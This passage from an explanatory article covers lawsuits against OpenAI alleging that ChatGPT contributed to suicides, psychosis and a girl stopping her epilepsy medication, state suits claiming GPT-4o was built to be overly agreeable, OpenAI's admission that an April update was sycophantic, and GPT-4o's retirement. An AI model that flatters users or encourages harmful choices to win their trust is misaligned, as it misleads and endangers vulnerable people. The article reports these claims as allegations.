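More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two for adults who say months of conversations with ChatGPT led them into psychosis. Another couple alleges that the chatbot helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medication before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*.

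A federal judge is hearing a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case or to wait for the state courts. That ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable, so that people would trust it and use it more, and of misleading them about its safety. They want damages, penalties and changes to the product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general.

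OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The lawsuits are about unusual cases, and we can learn little from an average about the few teenagers who use it for hours.

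The claims remain allegations. Conversation records can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but not what that person would have done without it. OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic and that such behaviour can raise mental health concerns, but this is not an admission that it caused anyone's death.

The update also cannot account for all of the alleged harm, though it is the clearest evidence of how training on approval can go wrong. Most users had it for about four days, but several plaintiffs describe conversations that went on for months. The coordinated cases concern the design of GPT-4o as a whole, and ChatGPT offered versions of that model from May 2024 until early 2026.

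### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. It brought the model back for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users said they needed more time to move their work to a new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The company withdrew GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered similar warmth. It did not mention the lawsuits. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, and that one woman told the BBC she had wept over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry.

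Their grief may reflect the dependence that critics had warned about or the loss of something that had helped them, and the number of signatures does not show which. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that software developers could continue to build products on GPT-4o, so the withdrawal was incomplete.
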